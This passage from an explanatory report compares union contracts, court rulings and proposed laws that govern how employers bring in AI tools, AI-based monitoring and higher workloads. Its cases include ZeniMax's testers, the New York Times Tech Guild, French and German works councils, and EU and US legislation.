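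CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025) runs until 30 April 2028. It covers testers and related staff but not the programmers who write the games. Most of the covered staff have minimum salaries between $50,000 and $89,000.

The contract's article on AI commits ZeniMax to six principles: AI systems must be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. CWA's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2025) labels these "Microsoft's AI policy", so the company had already made the same promises in general. The article also calls for AI that "augments human ingenuity and capabilities" and states a goal of benefiting workers, but it does not forbid ZeniMax to replace a tester with software. This is weaker than the requirement Axios reports, that AI support workers and not replace them.

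The contract's most specific obligation is a single sentence requiring ZeniMax to notify the union when AI or other automation may affect the testers' work and, if asked, to "bargain the impacts". ZeniMax therefore decides whether to introduce a tool, and the union can negotiate over the consequences, such as training, workload or job losses. A separate article requires at least 14 days' notice of changes to policies or established practices that affect working conditions.

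Suppose ZeniMax introduces an AI tool that drafts fault reports, and managers raise each tester's quota from 20 checks a day to 30. The contract lets management set "reasonable performance requirements, including quality and quantity of work". The union can ask to negotiate, but the company can hear the union's case, reject it and go ahead.

The union could then file a grievance, a formal complaint that the new quota is not "reasonable". The grievance would pass through three levels of management, each with 15 business days to hold a meeting and 15 more to answer. After that, the union could take it to an arbitrator, whose ruling binds both sides, but the hearing could be six months away. If managers used all the time allowed, the hearing would take place about ten months after the complaint. The testers would have to work to the new quota in the meantime, because the contract bans strikes,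 stoppages and slowdowns.

No-strike clauses are common in American contracts, and in return ZeniMax promises not to lock out its staff. But the ban on slowdowns also covers the informal limits on output that Baldamus described among factory workers, so the testers would break the contract if they quietly agreed to stop at 20 checks.

An individual tester has more protection against dismissal than against a bad rating. ZeniMax can discipline or dismiss regular staff only for just cause, and an arbitrator can overrule its decision. A tester can't take a performance review to arbitration, but can reply in writing and ask for a meeting with human resources.

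The contract is firmer on working time. A tester's normal week is 40 hours, and ZeniMax must ask for volunteers before it assigns overtime. Nobody may work more than 10 hours a day, 60 hours a week or six days in a row. After a week of more than 50 hours, the company can't require more than 50 the next week. These rules limit compulsory work to an average of 55 hours a week, which is well below a 72-hour schedule but still in the range that the World Health Organization linked to strokes and heart disease.

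Under another article of the contract, if ZeniMax assigns a tester duties well outside their usual role, it must describe them in writing, normally end the assignment within nine months and pay at least 8% extra, which is $4,160 a year for a tester on $52,000. A similar clause for engineers would discourage managers from handing them a departed designer's work. It would do less to limit the job expansion that Ranganathan and Ye observed, because people there often chose to take on the extra tasks.

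CWA's summary adds that ZeniMax must give the union 60 days' notice of layoffs and negotiate over their effects. Federal law requires the same notice only for large layoffs. The company can outsource testing, but not if that leads to layoffs or shorter hours for the testers.

The AI clause seems to have been little used so far. *It's in Your Contract*, a CWA article about how members are using AI clauses, describes a victory at the news organisation Politico but no dispute at ZeniMax. According to Axios, Politico's management introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission and dismantled them after the journalists forced it into arbitration. The case shows that an AI clause can be enforced, but it was about journalistic standards and the union's role, not workload.

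### The New York Times Tech Guild

The Times Tech Guild's contract directly covers software engineers. The guild's more than 700 members build The New York Times' websites and apps. Management refused to recognise the union in April 2021, and staff voted for it the following March. They struck for eight days around the November 2024 presidential election and ratified a three-year contract in December, according to the Times Tech Guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together*.

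The contract includes just-cause protection, guaranteed annual raises, on-call pay and limits on layoffs. On AI, it creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", which must meet twice a year if the Guild asks, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The committee can only discuss AI, which gives the Guild less power than a right to demand negotiations would, but other clauses in the contract have given the Guild a way to challenge how the company uses AI.

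In May 2026 the union accused the Times of breaching the contract by using AI programs to monitor engineers' performance. NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026) reports that the union filed two grievances and a charge under federal labour law. Benjamin Harnett, an engineer who chairs the Guild's AI committee, said AI analysis and "proxy metrics" could not accurately assess engineers' work. He compared them to an arbitrary story quota for journalists.

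The charge rests partly on the employer's duty to provide information. The union alleges that it asked three times between March and May how the company was using AI and that the Times refused to answer. The Amazon engineers who doubted that managers ignored their token counts had no comparable right to ask for the records.

### What a French works council can demand

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing new technology or significantly changing working conditions. They must also consult it on tools that monitor staff. The council needs enough time and precise written information to form an opinion, but that opinion doesn't bind the employer. The council's power comes mainly from the courts, which can suspend a project if the employer goes ahead before consultation ends.

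A court in Nanterre, near Paris, did this on 14 February 2025, in a case that the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes. The company had presented its plan for several AI tools to the works council in January 2024. It argued that it didn't need to consult the council about an experiment, but eventually opened a consultation. The council said that it lacked time and information, and that the company was already using the tools.

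Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer could use one of the programs, and the whole communications department had been trained on another. The judge found that this was more than an experiment and suspended the project until the consultation was over. The company had to pay the council €5,000 in damages and faced a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation, for 90 days. The council had asked for a penalty of €50,000 a day.

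The ruling was an emergency order, and other courts have since developed the rule. On 15 July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended AI writing tools at a trade-press company, according to L&E Global's *France* (2025). In May 2026, in what looks like the same dispute, the Paris Court of Appeal also ordered a suspension. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. It made no difference that some journalists had already been using AI on their own initiative.

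### Why a Hamburg court allowed ChatGPT

German works councils have a stronger right called co-determination. On certain subjects the employer can't act without the council's agreement, and if they fail to agree, a conciliation board decides. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg considered whether the use of ChatGPT at work was one of those subjects.

The employer had published guidelines that let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. The works council asked the court to make the company block ChatGPT, but the court refused. Schulke and Papke, lawyers who obtained the ruling, explain the court's reasons in *Germany*.

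The council has a say over rules of conduct at work, but the court held that the guidelines only concerned how people did their jobs. It also has a say over technology that monitors behaviour or performance, but the employer couldn't see into private accounts. The council's health claim failed because the court saw no concrete risk. The employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but failing to do so would not have justified a ban.

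Schulke and Papke accept that company accounts would have to be assessed differently. Engineers normally use coding agents through such accounts, and managers can see how many tokens each person uses. A German works council would therefore have a strong claim to co-determination over a ranking like Amazon's Kirorank. It could reject the ranking or insist that managers never see individual names.

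### Planned rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's most detailed rules on management by software protect only people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions.

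The European Commission wants to cover ordinary employees with a Quality Jobs Act. Its consultation in July 2026 listed AI and algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or assesses work) among five priorities. The Commission is due to publish the proposal on 15 December, according to the Slovak news report *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (Teraz.sk, 2026). Unions want the proposal reworked, according to the report's headline. industriAll Europe reports that European unions had already called the plans too weak and demanded binding law.

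DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws. The Act will draw on a separate consultation on the right to disconnect, which would let employees ignore work messages outside working hours. The platform rules took five years from proposal to national deadline, so a similar timetable would bring the new rules into force around the end of 2031.

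In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required employers to give notice when software helps them make employment decisions and to have a person review dismissals, but the governor vetoed it that October. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. Congress had made little progress by July 2026, according to Axios, although unions were backing bills called the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act.

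### Who can limit the amount of work

Most of these rules govern how employers use software to make decisions, and an employer can follow them all and still demand too much. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with EU data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. They add that employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes staff more efficient, even when staff spend much of their time correcting its mistakes.

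In February 2026, a Paris court ruled that an employer did not have to consult its works council about a four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant offered to volunteers, as CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* explains. Its reasons included that the trial was short and voluntary, and that the council's claims about intensified work were hypothetical. The judge added that higher productivity does not in itself endanger employees' health.

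A tool that removes tedious work can indeed raise output and make the job easier. But the ruling leaves councils with a problem of timing. They can't show that a tool will intensify work at their company before it arrives, and by the time they can, the employer has usually introduced it. The Hamburg court's demand for a concrete risk creates the same problem. A council could ask the employer to record hours, exhaustion and review loads during a trial of the tool, so that it has evidence before the full launch.

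Three months later, a ruling by the Paris Court of Appeal was more helpful to councils. The court required consultation partly because the editorial tool was likely to affect the "volume of tasks" assigned to staff. Even so, the employer only has to listen to the council's opinion about that volume.

German councils can do more. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to order overtime and to set the rates when pay depends on measured output. Neither requirement applies when a manager expects a salaried engineer to produce twice as many pull requests in the same 40 hours.

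| | New AI tools | Monitoring | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American engineers without a union | Can protest together | Can protest together | Can protest together |
| ZeniMax testers | Notice, then negotiation over effects | Notice, then negotiation over effects | Caps on hours, extra pay for outside duties, "reasonable" quotas |
| French works council | Consultation, with suspension if the employer skips it | Consultation | Non-binding opinion, if the tool affects working conditions |
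| German works council | Information and consultation | Agreement needed | Agreement needed for overtime and output-based pay rates |

Some American states regulate the pace of work in warehouses. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to disclose quotas in writing and has banned quotas that stop workers from taking their legal breaks or using the toilet. New York and other states have passed similar laws. A law like this would be harder to write for engineers, because warehouses can count boxes but nobody has found a good way to measure useful software.

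A company's union or works council is better placed than a legislature to judge what is reasonable. It could negotiate a rule that output targets stay the same for six months after a new tool arrives, and that managers count the time spent checking AI's work when they set the next target. It could also negotiate a limit on how many pull requests each engineer has to review. At the company that doubled its output, such a limit would have forced managers to either hire more reviewers or accept that more code would be merged unread.

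### Employers' objections

Employers' most practical objection is delay. Coding tools improve every few months, so a tool may be out of date by the time the works council gives its opinion. In the Nanterre case, the project was still on hold 13 months after the company presented it. The employer in the Copilot case had to go through a court case over a voluntary four-month pilot. *Intelligence artificielle*, another article by the same law firm, CMS, describes works councils going to court to force consultation.

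But much of the delay at Nanterre was avoidable. French law normally gives a council one month to deliver its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If the company had opened a proper consultation in January 2024, it could probably have launched the tools that spring, even if the council had opposed them. Courts can also allow genuine experiments, as the Copilot ruling shows.

Competition is a more serious objection. If one company agrees to hold its targets steady and a rival in another country doesn't, the rival may release products sooner. A union at a single company can't solve this, and the Quality Jobs Act would bind European employers but not their competitors in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The objection is stronger for a start-up racing to launch a product than for an established company with loyal customers. It also holds only if the extra work produces something customers want,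 but much of the additional code in the studies by Demirer and colleagues never reached a release.

Consultation can also benefit the employer. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The sample is small, and firms that agree to such an experiment may already have good relations with their staff. But the result fits Feng and colleagues' finding that developers with more control over their work were less burned out.

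### Bargaining over shorter hours

Negotiating over hours avoids the problem of measuring software output. Both sides can tell whether an engineer works 36 hours or 40, but they could argue for months about whether 44 pull requests are too many.

In the earlier hypothetical, where an engineer's output per hour rises by 25%, the employer and union could split the gain by cutting the week from 40 hours to 36 at the same salary. The engineer would produce 12.5% more per week (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125). Hourly pay would rise by 11%, and the salary cost per unit of output would fall by 11%. Both sides would be better off, although the employer would gain less than if the week stayed at 40 hours.

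The developers in Yegge's example couldn't take afternoons off individually, but a collective agreement changes the whole team's hours at once. It also gives staff a reason to tell managers how much time AI saves.

There is some evidence that companies can manage with shorter weeks. In a 2022 British trial, 61 organisations cut working time for about 2,900 employees without cutting pay. After six months, 56 of them chose to continue, and most employees reported less burnout. But the organisations had volunteered and there was no control group, so the trial can't show how a reluctant employer would fare.

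A rival that kept the 40-hour week would get 11% more output from each engineer than the company on 36 hours. That disadvantage matters if the company is short of engineering time, but less if customers are waiting on testing or design, or if tired engineers approve faults that others have to repair. METR's experiments also showed that the size of the AI gain is uncertain, so an employer would be unwise to promise a permanently shorter week based on how much time staff say they save. A six-month trial would be safer, with both sides agreeing in advance how to measure output and when to return to the old hours. OpenAI's proposal for a 32-hour week also relied on trials, but it required output to stay constant, so employees would take the whole gain as time off.

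Of the two American contracts, ZeniMax's keeps testers on a 40-hour week, and the Tech Guild doesn't list a shorter week among its gains. The Guild's three-year contract should run out around the end of 2027. ZeniMax's expires on 30 April 2028, along with its ban on strikes and slowdowns, so the testers will then have much more power to bargain over hours and quotas.
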